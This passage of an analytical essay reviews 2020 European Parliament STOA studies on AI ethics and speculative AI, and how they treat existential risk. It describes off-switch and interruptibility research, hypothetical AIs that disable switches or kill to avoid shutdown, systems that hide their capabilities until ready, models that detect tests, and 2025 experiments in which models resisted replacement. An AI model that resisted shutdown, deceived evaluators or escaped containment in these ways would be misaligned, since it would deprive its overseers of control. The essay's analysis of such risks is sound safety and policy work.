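Logs would matter more than they do for the fraud program. The study mentions a proposal to put data recorders in driverless cars, much as Kritikos wanted for robots, and a full record of an agent's actions would likewise help investigators. Whistleblower protection may carry over best, since a developer's own staff would probably be the first to notice a powerful system behaving dangerously.

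Human oversight carries over less well. An official can look at a fraud score and decide whether to investigate, but nobody can check thousands of small steps a day, and approving them in bulk would provide very little oversight. The council could still require a person to approve the few irreversible actions.

Most of these tools would be much weaker against the kind of AI that Häggström feared. Auditors predict a system's behaviour from tests, which a machine that hid its real goal could pass. Koene and colleagues treat the technical side of accountability largely as a question of whether a system behaves according to its specification. The paperclip machine meets that standard, because the mistake is in the specification. Strict liability would not help either, because it would not deter a company from causing a catastrophe that left nobody to sue.

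Accountability also depends on people being able to learn from failure. ProPublica could expose COMPAS because the harm was visible and society survived it. A risk of extinction needs to be controlled in advance, and Koene and colleagues considered a form of advance control. They reviewed Tutt's proposal for an agency that would approve dangerous algorithms before anyone used them, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, and they gave their own regulator the power to refuse some uses. However, developers would already have built and run a system before applying for approval. To deal with an AI that might escape control during development, the regulator would also need authority over how companies build and test their systems.

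## The March 2020 study on the ethics of AI

In March 2020 STOA published *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, in which Bird, Fox-Skelly and colleagues surveyed organisations that were drawing up ethical principles for AI and sorted their concerns into twelve kinds of harm, the twelfth being existential risk. They started from people's worries, including worries about things that may never happen, whereas Koene and colleagues had started from harms that had already happened.

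### Who wrote it and how

According to Kritikos (2020), in *Mapping the AI ethics initiatives terrain*, the panel ordered the study after its chair, Eva Kaili, proposed it. Kritikos managed the project. The six authors worked at the Science Communication Unit of the University of the West of England. One of them, Alan Winfield, had been involved in robot ethics for years and co-chaired a committee in the ethics initiative of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). He welcomed the initiative's first report in the Robohub article *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016).

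While the study was under way, the University of the West of England described its focus on a project page, *EU Parliament*, as "immediate issues faced by society". At that stage the authors planned two case studies, on healthcare and driverless cars. They later added one on warfare.

Bird and colleagues first used academic literature to identify the main ethical issues, from jobs and privacy to the environment. They then surveyed the ethics initiatives, technical standards and national AI strategies that existed around May 2019. Finally, they looked for gaps by comparing the issues with two international frameworks, one from the EU and one from the OECD. Kritikos calls the survey of initiatives a scoping review, meaning one that maps what exists in a field. Such a review can show who worries about extinction, but it is not designed to assess whether they are right.

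The study also includes interviews with John Havens, of the IEEE's ethics initiative, and Jack Stilgoe, who works on science and technology studies at University College London. Havens thought the biggest risk was that people would lose the ability to think for themselves, much as they were already forgetting how to read maps. Stilgoe thought the biggest question was inequality, and who benefits from AI. None of their printed remarks concerns superintelligence or extinction. A third interview, with someone who worked on AI safety, would have been easy to arrange, since Häggström had spoken at STOA's workshop.

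In the introduction, Bird and colleagues call general AI a long-term research goal. Their example of something still distant is a care robot that can cook for an elderly person, wash the dishes, and help with dressing and bathing. Their account of AI ethics includes data privacy, bias and jobs, as well as long-term concerns about systems "reaching or exceeding human-equivalent capabilities", which they call superintelligence. Häggström had used that word more strictly. The difference matters because people may still be able to control a machine that only equals them.

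### One initiative out of 22

The survey's main table covers 22 initiatives and names their funders where known. It lists existential risk as a main issue for only one, the Future of Life Institute, a private American organisation whose donors included Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn of Skype. The institute's other listed concerns are an arms race in autonomous weapons, human control of AI, and the dangers of general or superintelligent AI. It published the Asilomar principles, which Koene and colleagues had considered too abstract to help developers.

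On this count, existential risk was a minority concern. But the count depends on which organisations are in the table, and the table omits the research groups that worked most on the subject, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Brundage had worked. The study was looking for ethics initiatives, which is some reason to leave out research institutes, but it included one, the AI Now Institute.

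The table also understates the IEEE's interest in general AI. It lists the IEEE's concerns as human rights, well-being, accountability, transparency and awareness of misuse. But the first draft of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, released in 2016, had a seven-page section on the safety of general AI and superintelligence, and the second draft kept it, according to an outline by Explore AI Ethics (2017). Bird and colleagues rely mostly on the 2019 edition, which they call one of the most substantial documents on the ethics of AI, but they also cite IEEE material from 2017. Winfield had worked on the first draft, so he very probably knew that the engineers had taken general AI seriously.

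If the IEEE counts, two of the 22 initiatives had dealt with the subject at some length, which is still a small minority. But the IEEE is a standards body, so it is harder to dismiss as eccentric than a charity with famous donors.

### A category mostly about weapons

The executive summary puts existential risk last in a list of harms. It then discusses most of the listed harms in turn, but not existential risk. Where that discussion might be expected, the summary has a sentence about autonomous weapons, which attract attention because they could seriously harm society.

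The same substitution occurs throughout the survey. Each of the twelve categories starts with one or more questions. The questions on existential risk are how to avoid an AI arms race, how to reduce and regulate potential harm in advance, and how to keep advanced machine learning "both progressive and manageable", but none of them mentions the end of humanity.

The discussion that follows is about 370 words long, roughly half the length of the discussion of human rights and more than twice that of environmental harm. More than half of the passage is about autonomous weapons.

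It opens with an example from the Future of Life Institute. A person in charge of a hydroelectric project does not hate ants but floods an anthill because it is in the area that the water will cover. The institute wants AI safety research to ensure that humanity is never in the ants' position. The example illustrates Häggström's argument that the danger comes from a very capable agent with a goal that takes no account of the victims.

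Bird and colleagues introduce the example less well. They explain that AI systems will keep learning, become more intelligent and perhaps develop aims at odds with those of humans. But the dam builder's aims never change. The ants drown because the builder is powerful and didn't consider them when planning. A reader who remembered only the explanation would think the danger depended on a machine acquiring new goals, which is only one way it could arise.

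Bird and colleagues then discuss autonomous weapons and the IEEE's proposals for keeping them under human control. Weapons that pick their own targets could kill a great many people, but they do not obviously threaten human survival. One could argue that they might, for instance by starting a war between nuclear powers. Bird and colleagues mention an arms race and its geopolitical effects but do not make this argument.

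This makes it hard to tell which organisation was worried about which risk. According to the study, the Foundation for Responsible Robotics wants regulation before harm occurs, and the UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, covers "this risk" explicitly. Both remarks follow the passage on weapons and most naturally refer to it. A hasty reader could conclude that several organisations had warned of human extinction, but in the passage only the Future of Life Institute does so.

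The passage ends with three of the institute's principles: people should plan for possible longer-term risks, avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, and recognise that advanced AI could be a profound change in the history of life on Earth. The advice about upper limits is useful even to a legislator who has no opinion on extinction, because a law based on the assumption that AI will stay roughly as it is can quickly go out of date.

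Under "safety and trust", Bird and colleagues report another of the institute's principles as the norm that AI should be developed only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals and for the benefit of all humanity. In the institute's list, this principle is about superintelligence. Replacing "superintelligence" with "AI" turns a condition on building the most powerful machines into general advice on winning public trust.

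Far more of the initiatives address human control. The ninth category includes how AI can remain under complete human control even as it develops and learns, though the discussion there is mostly about the misuse of personal data, hacking and public education. The study reports that people must keep control of AI, that its behaviour must be predictable, and that most initiatives raise the issue. It does not describe how anyone might lose control or what would happen if they did.

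### Extinction and the off switch

The study describes human extinction plainly in an earlier chapter, in a section on public trust. Bird and colleagues write that people fear a superintelligence that takes control of resources and outcompetes the human species. They add a related fear, that an AI with goals carefully aligned with human needs might develop subgoals that are not. The study uses "aligned" in its technical sense here, which is rare in STOA's texts.

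The study takes an example from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. A robot that is learning to play better chess finds that it loses practice time when people switch it off at night, and it learns to shoot them. This improves on Boucher's account of runaway AI, because the robot needs only an ordinary goal and a gun and does not have to be conscious.

Bird and colleagues then write that most researchers agree this threat is unlikely. They cite no survey, and "unlikely" could mean one chance in five or one in a million. Boucher had at least argued that some unlikely outcomes are serious enough to deserve reflection. Bird and colleagues still want humans to keep ultimate oversight, but their stated reason is to maintain trust in AI. This is odd, because if the danger is real, people need a working off switch whether or not it increases their trust.

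The next page is the study's best passage on long-term risk because it describes research on the problem, which Boucher and Kritikos did not describe in 2019. The research concerns a "big red button" that lets people interrupt a system. The difficulty with such a button is clearest in reinforcement learning, in which a program receives points for good results and learns to repeat whatever earned them. If people keep interrupting the program, it earns fewer points, so it may learn to avoid people, disable the button or harm whoever reaches for it.

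Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed changing how the program learns. They showed that, in certain types of reinforcement learning, people can interrupt the program without it learning to avoid interruptions, and it can still learn the best way to do its task. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed a button that moves the program into a simulated world, where it can keep collecting points without hurting anyone.

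A third proposal, from Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is to keep the machine uncertain about what people want. A made-up example shows why this could work. Suppose a robot has a plan that, as far as it knows, is equally likely to be worth 10 points to its owner or to cost her 8. If it goes ahead without asking, it gains 1 point on average. If it leaves the off switch alone, and the owner knows whether the plan is good, she will stop the plan only if it is bad. That is worth 5 points on average, so the robot does better with a working switch.

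The idea works only if the robot stays uncertain about its plan's value and the owner is right most of the time. In the example, a robot that is certain its plan is worth 10 points gains nothing from the switch, and it has a reason to disable the switch if it thinks the owner might press it by mistake.

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz objected to the whole red-button approach. They argued that by the time anyone reaches for the button, the system has already gone wrong and is trying to stop them. They also thought red buttons drew attention to imaginary future machines and away from the problem of holding present ones to account. Instead, they wanted each system to contain an "ethical core" that constantly tests the system's decisions in simulated situations and looks for deviant behaviour. The core would stay hidden from the rest of the system, which could then never learn to work around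 it.

The objection about timing is a good one, and continual testing is sensible for present systems too. But the ethical core depends on the machine never finding out that it is being tested. Arnold and Scheutz had replaced the problem of protecting a button with the problem of keeping the tests secret from the machine.

Bird and colleagues also discuss keeping a "human in the loop", a person who supervises an automated system. Following the researcher Iyad Rahwan, they say this person can correct mistakes, such as a credit program that has an applicant's age wrong, and can take the blame if something goes wrong. Rahwan wanted society as a whole to oversee algorithms that affect millions of people. These are good arguments for supervising systems that make mistakes, but they do not show how to supervise a system that resists supervision.

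### The safety mindset and the happiness machine

Two other passages are relevant to the same problem, though the study does not connect them with it. One describes the "safety mindset", an idea taken from the IEEE. Researchers with this mindset try to identify and prevent unintended behaviour before it occurs, and build systems that are "safe by design". The IEEE also wanted institutions to set up review boards for AI projects, and researchers to share what they learned about safety.

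The idea of a safety mindset probably goes back to the section on general AI in the IEEE's drafts. The first technical issue in the second draft's version of that section concerns systems that gain autonomy across a wider variety of domains. Bird and colleagues put the safety mindset under "safety and trust", between general remarks about reliability and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's advice on communicating with the public. It is still one of the most useful suggestions in the study for anyone worried about long-term risk. Unlike most of Koene and colleagues' remedies, it applies while people are still building a system. Bird and colleagues included it in the executive summary but did not turn it into a policy option.

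The other passage is in an appendix on building ethical robots. Programmers can write moral rules into a machine or let it learn morality for itself. The study warns about the second method with the example of a robot that must choose whatever leads to the most happiness. The robot might work out that it would reach this goal faster by first improving its ability to learn. It could then rob, lie and kill for a while to become "an ethical paragon later".

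This is Häggström's instrumental convergence thesis, though the study doesn't use that name. The appendix also covers the ethical half of the alignment problem, the question of which goals a machine should have. Bird and colleagues explain that moral theories contradict one another and that philosophers have not agreed on which is right. They report Kyle Bogosian's suggestion that designers should therefore make machines fundamentally uncertain about morality, which resembles Hadfield-Menell's idea about the off switch. Together, the ants, the chess robot and the happiness machine cover much of what Häggström had told the Parliament in 2018, but they appear in three different places and the study doesn't connect them.

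### From survey to advice

In Chapter 6, Bird and colleagues compare the issues they had found with the OECD's AI principles, which 42 countries had adopted by then, and with the EU's strategy and ethics guidelines. They find shortcomings on the environment, human psychology, inequality and bias, democracy, and finance. They do not ask whether either framework deals with existential risk. Their closest remark is that the EU guidelines discuss human oversight and a "stop button", while the OECD principles mention neither.

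The European Parliamentary Research Service's separate options brief, *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (2020), limits the comparison to the EU guidelines. It contains nothing about existential risk, superintelligence or loss of control. The table gives approximate word counts for several subjects in the survey and the brief.

| Subject | Survey of initiatives | Gap in chapter 6 | Options brief |
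|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 160 words | Yes | Four options |
| Inequality and work | 850 words, in two categories | Yes | Five options |
| Emotional harm and relationships | 500 words | Yes | Nothing |
| Financial crime | Nothing | Yes | One general remark |
| Existential risk | 370 words | No | Nothing |

Brief coverage in the survey did not keep a subject out of the policy proposals. Environmental harm had the shortest discussion of the twelve categories, yet the brief proposes cost-benefit studies, monitoring of energy use, published carbon footprints, and laws that steer innovation towards environmental priorities. One advantage was that environmental harm could be quantified. According to the study, developing a language-processing model could produce about one and a half times the carbon emissions of a car over its whole life, but there was no comparable figure for extinction.

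Besides existential risk, the brief leaves out Chapter 6's call for more attention to how robots might change human relationships, most of the material on AI-assisted crime, and all of the case study on warfare. At four pages, it could not cover everything in the study.

In the brief, the European Parliamentary Research Service cites the Future of Life Institute for its views on economics. It cites one of the institute's articles for the option of declaring that AI is not a private good and should benefit everyone, and another of its pages when suggesting taxes on AI to help displaced workers. It also cites a remark, co-written by Brundage, that private companies will not spread the benefits of research fairly by themselves. The institute and Brundage were two of the sources that had warned about losing control of the technology, but they helped shape the advice only on who should profit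 from AI.

Some of the general options could also have served long-term safety. One is to give developers the burden of proving that their systems are safe. This would be a demanding rule for very capable AI, since in 2020 nobody knew how to prove that such a system was safe. Another is to develop new forms of technology assessment, so that governments understand a technology while they can still shape it. Kritikos repeated both options in his July 2020 summary of the study. He mentioned autonomous weapons and the harm they could do to society, but not existential risk.

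### Other people's concern, or a dropped subject

Bird and colleagues could fairly reply that they were reporting other people's worries and did more than they had to. They attributed the argument about superintelligence to the Future of Life Institute and gave it a reasonable amount of space, considering how few of their 22 initiatives had raised it. The university had also said that the study would focus on immediate issues.

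This is a fair defence of the survey's proportions but a weaker one of its accuracy. An accurate survey would have mentioned the IEEE's work on general AI, kept the word "superintelligence" in the principle about superintelligence, and separated the risk of extinction from the risk of autonomous weapons. The survey also went beyond reporting when it said that most researchers thought the threat unlikely, a claim about expert opinion that needed evidence.

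The defence does not cover the advice. In chapter 6 the authors made their own judgements about which issues to compare with the frameworks and which shortcomings to call gaps. They could have argued that extinction was too remote, that guidelines for ordinary AI were the wrong place for it, or that no policy available in 2020 would help. Members of the Parliament could then have debated those reasons. The study gives no reason for dropping the subject at this stage.

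Existential risk may have dropped out by chapter 6 without anyone deciding to omit it. Chapter 6 largely follows the headings of chapter 2, the review of academic literature, and refers back to them by number, but existential risk has a heading only in chapter 3. The closest section in chapter 2 is the one on control, and when the study breaks down the discussion of trust, it refers back to fairness, transparency and accountability but not to control. With six authors and more than ninety pages, a subject could easily be lost from one chapter to the next, especially if none of the six was responsible for it.

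## The June 2020 study and its chapters on speculative AI

In June 2020, three months after the ethics survey, STOA published *Artificial intelligence*, a study that Boucher alone wrote by expanding his two briefings of March 2019. Of the 60 pages of main text, about five deal with possible future kinds of AI, and three with the opportunities and dangers these might bring. Nearly half of the study is a chapter of options for action, which the briefings lacked.

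When the study came out, the European Commission had just closed the consultation on its white paper on AI, and the Parliament had voted to set up a special committee on the subject (Boucher, 2020, *New STOA study on artificial intelligence*). Members would soon have to make decisions about AI, and many needed an introduction to it.

### Definitions and a debate

Boucher's definitions of general AI and superintelligence had hardly changed since 2019, but his definition of the singularity had. The briefing defined it as the moment when AI becomes able to produce even more intelligent and independent AI. The main text of the study adds that AI also breaks free from human control at that moment and starts on a runaway course, although the glossary keeps the shorter definition. Because the longer definition includes the loss of control, it leaves no term for machines designing better machines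 under human supervision, which is the case legislators could do most about.

In 2019 Boucher briefly considered whether incremental improvements to existing methods could lead to speculative AI, and judged that they probably would not. In the 2020 study he reports a debate on the question, in which some experts point to Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip will double every two years, or suggest that today's AI could help produce the next generation. Boucher answers that most experts agree there are fundamental limits both to Moore's law and to the current kind of AI. Some of these critics think a breakthrough could still make general AI possible, or even inevitable, while others are more sceptical.

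He gives no source for his claim about what most experts agree on, although he footnotes much smaller claims. Bird and colleagues had done the same when they wrote that most researchers thought a takeover by superintelligence unlikely. Both statements may have been true in 2020. But members of the Parliament who cannot judge the technical arguments have to rely on such statements, so these needed references more than most.

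### Six possible routes

The evolutionary route starts from a training method that has already worked. An engineer creates 100 random neural networks, makes them play chess against one another, deletes the worst players, and combines and mutates the better ones to make replacements. After many generations, the population can produce a player that beats most people without ever studying a human game. To evolve general intelligence this way, developers would have to simulate a whole environment with many species of network. Evolution took millions of years to get from the first neurons to humans, but Boucher lists some shortcuts. Developers could leave out organs, flight and ageing, rescue populations from evolutionary dead ends, and select for general intelligence alone.

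That last shortcut is harder than it sounds, because the simulation needs a test of general intelligence that no network can pass by a narrow trick. In 2019 Boucher remarked that the field had avoided defining intelligence in machine terms since it began. He left this remark out of the 2020 study, although it would have been most useful in the discussion of this shortcut.

He also narrowed his conclusion. The briefing had followed Collins in tying intelligence to human society and a human body, but in the study Boucher makes this claim only about *human* intelligence. The evolved networks might still find surprising solutions to interesting problems, and he wonders whether people could relate to them. This position is better because a machine does not have to think like a person to be useful or dangerous, and one whose reasoning people could not follow would be harder to supervise.

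Brain emulation would avoid that strangeness by copying a human brain in software. If the copy worked, developers might get a superintelligence by running it faster, or for centuries so that it could study every subject in every language. Boucher considers this firmly speculative. The EU-funded, billion-euro Human Brain Project had made some progress in mapping mouse brains, but its models were incomplete and ran much slower than real time. The briefing's passage on emulation had ended with the questions of whether deleting such a brain would be murder and owning it slavery. In the study, Boucher asks only what an emulated brain might experience, including "existential terror".

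His account of quantum computing is less reliable. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a quantum bit can be in both states at once, so 50 of them can be in more than a trillion states. Boucher infers that a quantum computer could search for a one-in-a-trillion combination by checking every possibility in a single operation. But reading the machine's state yields only one result, so the program must first make the right answer likely to appear. With no other clues, the best quantum method takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of possibilities, so searching a trillion combinations would take about a million steps instead of a trillion.

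In 2019 Google announced that its 54-qubit quantum computer had taken 200 seconds to finish a calculation that might take a supercomputer 10,000 years, but the calculation had no practical use. Boucher thought a general-purpose quantum computer would need closer to a million qubits and would probably not exist for at least a decade. Even then, it would speed up AI without solving the problem of how to make it general.

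The study covers the remaining routes more briefly. AI with background knowledge of the world, such as how animals move and look from different angles, might learn to recognise an unfamiliar animal from two or three photographs. Robots might build better computers for AI to run on, although Boucher now treats robotics as a companion to AI and doubts that it is a route in itself. He describes AI that draws on gene editing and synthetic biology as a distant speculation.

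### Why he thought AI needed a new paradigm

Boucher's scepticism came from how the systems of the time worked. Language programs represented each word by the words that usually appear near it. A developer could subtract "man" from "king", add "woman" and get "queen", but the program had no concept of monarchy. Another program, trained to tell dogs from wolves, did well on its pictures, but only by detecting snow in the background.

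He concludes from cases like these that AI does not understand the world in a meaningful way, feel emotions or have imagination as people do. It also needs much more information than people do to learn a task, and its abilities do not transfer well to other tasks. He writes that even if AI advanced quickly, overcoming these limits would take at least one substantial paradigm shift.

Only the points about information and transfer bear directly on general AI as he defines it. His definition concerns behaviour, so a machine that felt nothing, and understood nothing in his sense, could still meet it. Such a machine could also be dangerous, because the harm in the paperclip example depends on the machine's competence and does not require feeling or understanding of this kind.

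Boucher expected general AI to remain speculative "for many years to come". A footnote to that sentence gives the study's only dates for it, from a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The median AI expert in the survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2045 and a 90% chance by 2075, with superintelligence some 30 years later. Boucher adds that some people find Bostrom too optimistic about the pace of progress, but points out that Bostrom had thought a program might beat the world champion at Go within a decade, and it took three years.

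The footnote is an improvement on the 2019 briefings, which gave no date, but it fits badly with the main text. In 2020, the year 2045 was only 25 years away, and legislators who plan for pensions and climate change would not normally treat an even chance of such an upheaval in that time as too remote to plan for. The experts may have been wrong, and the results of such surveys depend on who answers. But Boucher had evidence that many experts expected the necessary breakthroughs within most of his readers' lifetimes, and he mentioned it only in a footnote.

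### Runaway AI, rewritten

Boucher also rewrote his paragraph on runaway AI, bringing it closer in some ways to Häggström's essay, which he now cites for the paperclip story. In 2019 he described the machines that developed their own goals as having some form of consciousness. In the study he drops this condition and argues instead that humans are intelligent enough to form their own objectives, so a true general AI should be able to do the same. He also calls the paperclip task innocent but "carelessly defined" and, like Häggström, attributes the mistake to the people who set the goal.

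In the briefing, Boucher imagined a machine that hid its abilities because it expected people to switch it off. In the study, the machine hides both its capabilities and its intentions until it is ready to act, but he no longer explains why. This cut weakens the story, because the explanation was the part most useful to a policymaker. It shows why an off switch and a safety test could both fail.

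Boucher himself added that the AI of 2020 presented no such risks, which was true. He also claimed that utopian visions of runaway AI are "conspicuous by their absence", because they require an optimism about such a powerful technology that is beyond most people's imagination. This is wrong. The study's key references include a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had spent years promoting a singularity that would transform human life for the better. Boucher was right, however, that in the utopian version the machine must also be good for people.

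A new subsection covers the possibility that AI will fade into obscurity. Interest and investment had collapsed twice before, in the 1970s and the 1990s, in periods known as "AI winters". Boucher sees obscurity as the true opposite of both utopia and dystopia, because both assume that AI will matter a great deal. Classing a winter as speculative was fair-minded, because predicting one requires evidence like any other forecast, though people who expect AI to fizzle out often present their view as plain realism.

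Boucher's argument for taking extreme outcomes seriously became slightly stronger. In 2019 he asked only for some reflection, and he now asks for "reflection and preparation". The executive summary is much weaker than the body of the study, which presents runaway AI as an existential threat to humanity. The summary lists escape from human control alongside job losses and artificial emotions, and calls these "interesting – yet speculative – philosophical questions". Boucher used the same phrase when he announced the study, and none of its five key messages concerns general AI. Many legislators read only the summary of a long document, and those who did so here would have seen loss of control described only as a speculative philosophical question.

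### When the machine is usually right

In 2019 Boucher treated the loss of human autonomy as an extension of two existing problems, overuse of AI and the power of large companies. The June 2020 study describes how people could lose autonomy without anyone deceiving or forcing them. If they built a general AI and knew that it made better decisions than they did, they might come to rely on it for everything.

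A made-up example shows how strong the pressure could be. A hospital's program gives the right yes-or-no diagnosis 95% of the time, a doctor is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the program is right in about 77% of cases. If its overall accuracy improves to 99%, that share rises to about 95%. A doctor who keeps overruling the program will soon find this hard to defend to a patient's family or a court.

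In his pages on current AI, Boucher cites experiments in which people abandoned their own correct decisions because an automated system gave them bad advice. He also warns that people who rely on such tools don't get the practice they need to supervise them. The doctor's 85% would therefore probably fall over the years, making it even less sensible to overrule the program.

In the briefing, Boucher had argued that human and machine autonomy need not be a zero-sum game, because AI could help people make better decisions of their own. In the study, he suggests that they might be one. He also leaves out his earlier warning that large international companies would probably own any AI that ran a whole transport or security system. That is a pity, because the owner of a machine may control the decisions that people hand over to it.

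It also matters what "better" means. Doctors broadly agree on what counts as a correct diagnosis, so they can measure whether a program diagnoses better than they do. A general AI that set a country's budget could be better only at meeting some goal, which somebody would have to choose. A public impressed by how well the machine reached goals might let it choose them too. Boucher comes close to this point when he treats the question of whether people or machines follow instructions as a new form of old questions about knowledge and power. Letting the machine choose the goals is the danger in his speculative pages that requires the fewest assumptions about the machine, since it does not have to resist anyone or want anything.

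### Artificial consciousness

The 2019 briefing discussed artificial consciousness as a possible red line. The study covers it in the same subsection as emotions and free will. Boucher writes that a conscious AI would need to be aware of itself, of what it is doing and of why. To have something like free will, it would have to go beyond coded instructions. He writes that the AI of 2020 clearly lacked all three qualities, and that an AI with all of them is perhaps the most distant future he discusses.

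He explains well why the subject would matter. Courts punish people on the assumption that they choose freely, and societies protect people's rights partly because they believe that people can suffer. Copying a brain or evolving one in a simulation would therefore raise the question of whether the result could suffer or deserved rights. But his threshold is too high for the moral question. An animal can suffer without knowing why it does what it does, and Metzinger's worry in 2018 was about machines that suffer, whether or not they have free will.

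The language is milder than in the briefing. "Potentially infinite" suffering has become a "potential for suffering", and the section on red lines is gone. Autonomous weapons, the other red line, now appear among the chapter's current problems.

### Four options out of 114

The chapter on what to do lists 114 options, from free internet access in libraries to taxes on digital companies. Boucher does not recommend any particular set. Many of the options deal with jobs, which he classes partly as a speculative issue. Four of the others name a speculative risk.

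One is to control the pace of development. Authorities could limit research on new capabilities to incremental advances and give the public and experts time to examine each one. Boucher takes the link to superintelligence from Bostrom, who argued that people might manage a "slow take-off" more easily than a sudden one. If a system's abilities grow over years, people can find its faults while they can still correct them, which may be impossible if the same growth takes days. This is the most important of the four, but Boucher does not explain who would decide what counts as incremental, or how Europe could slow down companies in other countries.

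International collaboration would be much easier to start, because the EU already funds international research and no one would have to agree that the danger is near. Boucher suggests joint research and policy talks on artificial consciousness and self-improving AI, with more governments and companies from outside Europe, so that participants already know one another if they ever need to respond together.

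"Walled-off AI" is the study's only technical option aimed at runaway AI. Developers could keep a system off the internet, let information flow in only one direction, or prevent it from producing commands that a computer can execute. They could also build it as an "oracle" that only answers specific questions, an idea from a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. Boucher oddly lists walled-off AI among fixes that lie beyond today's technology, although anyone can already disconnect a computer from the internet. Nobody knows whether isolation would contain a superintelligence, since someone has to read the oracle's answers, and a clever enough answer might persuade that person to release it. Commercial incentives have also worked against isolation. By 2026 companies were selling AI agents on their ability to use the internet and run programs by themselves.

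The last of the four is about moratoriums, and Boucher mentions artificial consciousness as one possible target. He mostly repeats his 2019 warning about enforcement and adds that a ban depends on wide consensus and trust.

Other options could help with speculative risks, although Boucher does not mention such risks when he describes them. The precautionary principle would make developers show that a risky application is safe before using it, and his example is a driverless car in a crowded area. He also suggests kill switches that let people stop a system immediately. Like Arnold and Scheutz, he recognises that a switch may come too late, and he also wants continual monitoring. He does not mention that a system might learn to avoid being switched off, although Bird and colleagues had described research on that problem three months earlier in a study he cites elsewhere.

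Boucher's 114 options do not include EU funding for research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The option on advanced research deals with university networks, visas and competition from private-sector salaries. Still, the four options were more than the 2019 briefings or the ethics study had offered, and a committee could have started on the collaboration at once.

### What Boucher meant by alignment

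Boucher's use of the word "alignment" helps explain why the study has no option on alignment research. His summary lists AI's "alignment with social values" among the current challenges, and in his last key message he asks for safeguards to align AI with European values and EU law. When he writes that a copied brain would maintain "alignment with human intelligence", he means that the copy would resemble human intelligence. The briefing had mentioned machines whose goals "might not align" with those of their creators, but the study's version of that passage doesn't use the word.

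A subsection called "Value alignment" explains the social meaning of the term. Algorithms carry values and reinforce them through use. If those values depart too far from what most people accept, the public objects, as it did to some uses of facial recognition. Developers can build in values such as privacy from the start, by writing them as instructions in symbolic AI or by controlling the training data in machine learning. They can also limit a system to particular settings and assess its impact.

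This is a legitimate use of the word, and probably the more natural one for a parliament, but it describes a different problem. One of Boucher's examples shows the difference. He warns that programs that set prices might learn to collude with one another without their owners knowing. If a shop owner wants to fix prices and the program does it, the program is doing what its owner intends but breaking the law. If the owner only asked for higher profits and didn't want collusion, the program has also failed in the technical sense, because it has pursued a badly specified goal. A competition authority can deal with the dishonest owner, but the honest one needs a better way of telling the program what to do. Choosing the training data carefully may not be enough, as the program that looked for snow suggests.

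Boucher points out that values change. He thinks it would be inexcusable to build AI with the values of the 1920s, and that people in 2120 may feel the same about ours. He therefore proposes "flexibility-by-design", with open-source software, a variety of companies and more reusable and recyclable components. These measures suit a society that has become dependent on one company's products, but they would do little about a capable machine that resists changes to its goals. Häggström had expected almost any capable machine to resist such changes. Letting future generations revise a powerful AI's values would require solving the technical problem that Boucher leaves out.

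STOA's writers never settled on one meaning of "alignment". Häggström used the technical sense, as Bird and colleagues did briefly, while Koene and colleagues treated the term as too vague to be useful. By mid-2020, a member of the Parliament could have read about alignment in several STOA documents without realising the word had more than one meaning.

### How the technical judgements have held up

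Much of Boucher's case for a paradigm shift rested on the claim that AI's abilities do not transfer well between tasks, and this claim has held up least well. A few weeks before his study appeared, OpenAI had described GPT-3, a language model that could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples. By late 2026 a single model could write software, translate, interpret images and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. Such models are neural networks trained with gradient descent and reinforcement learning, both of which Boucher explains in his chapter on existing methods.

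Boucher could reply that language models were the paradigm shift he had called for. This has some merit, since the best models of 2026 work very differently from the word-prediction tools he described. But their basic design dates from 2017, and much of the improvement came from more computing power and data. Whether they count as general AI depends on the definition. They come close to meeting Boucher's, which requires intelligence in a wide range of contexts. They still fall short of Häggström's list of human abilities, because they can talk about nursing and basketball but cannot do either.

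Boucher's point about information also still stands, since language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. He was right about quantum computing too, as useful general-purpose quantum computers have not arrived. He was too cautious about watermarks that identify AI-generated content. He listed them as a speculative fix, but some companies now build them into their products.

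The survey in his footnote gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2045, which could seem bold in 2020. By 2026 several leading developers and forecasters expected human-level AI within a few years. Others still doubted this, but 2045 had become a fairly cautious date.

The clearest change concerns machines that hide what they can do. In 2025 and 2026, evaluators found that advanced models often noticed when a situation looked like a test. This is far from the secret plotting in the runaway story, but a machine would need to tell tests from ordinary use to deceive its testers. Evaluators therefore find good behaviour harder to interpret, since a model may act differently when it doesn't detect a test.

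Boucher's option on mandatory audits contains a good analogy for this problem, although he used it for another purpose. He cites the car emissions scandal as proof that testing a finished product is not always enough, and that inspectors sometimes need access to its inner workings. The cars' software detected the official test and reduced emissions while it lasted. Access to the inner workings is the right remedy for AI as well, but it is harder to apply because nobody can yet read a large neural network as fully as inspectors could read the cars' software.

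In another footnote he reports the view that it is unsafe for an AI to value its own future existence, and calls the question "somewhat moot" because AI could not reflect on such things. The question is less moot now, because in staged experiments in 2025 some language models took steps to avoid being shut down or replaced. The experiments do not show that the models valued their existence, but Häggström's argument about instrumental goals does not require an AI to do so.

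It would be unfair to blame Boucher for missing developments that surprised many specialists. He wrote that nobody can predict the future and that people should examine many possible paths. But he could have told his readers what evidence would show that he was wrong. His remarks about data and transfer would have served this purpose well. A legislator who knew that general AI depended on transfer between tasks would have had a reason to reconsider when language models began to show it.

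### Two notes on work and words

Boucher also covered parts of this subject in STOA's two-page "What if...?" format. The first of these notes, *What if artificial intelligence made work obsolete?* (Boucher, 2020), came out in March 2020, and he reused much of it in the study. He imagines AI that works at least as well as people and never takes holidays, falls ill or joins a union. He starts with programs that review legal documents. Lawyers still have to check the results, but the same work takes fewer hours. Some jobs may go, unless lower prices bring in more clients or the technology creates new roles. Estimates of the share of jobs that AI could automate ranged from 14% to 47%.

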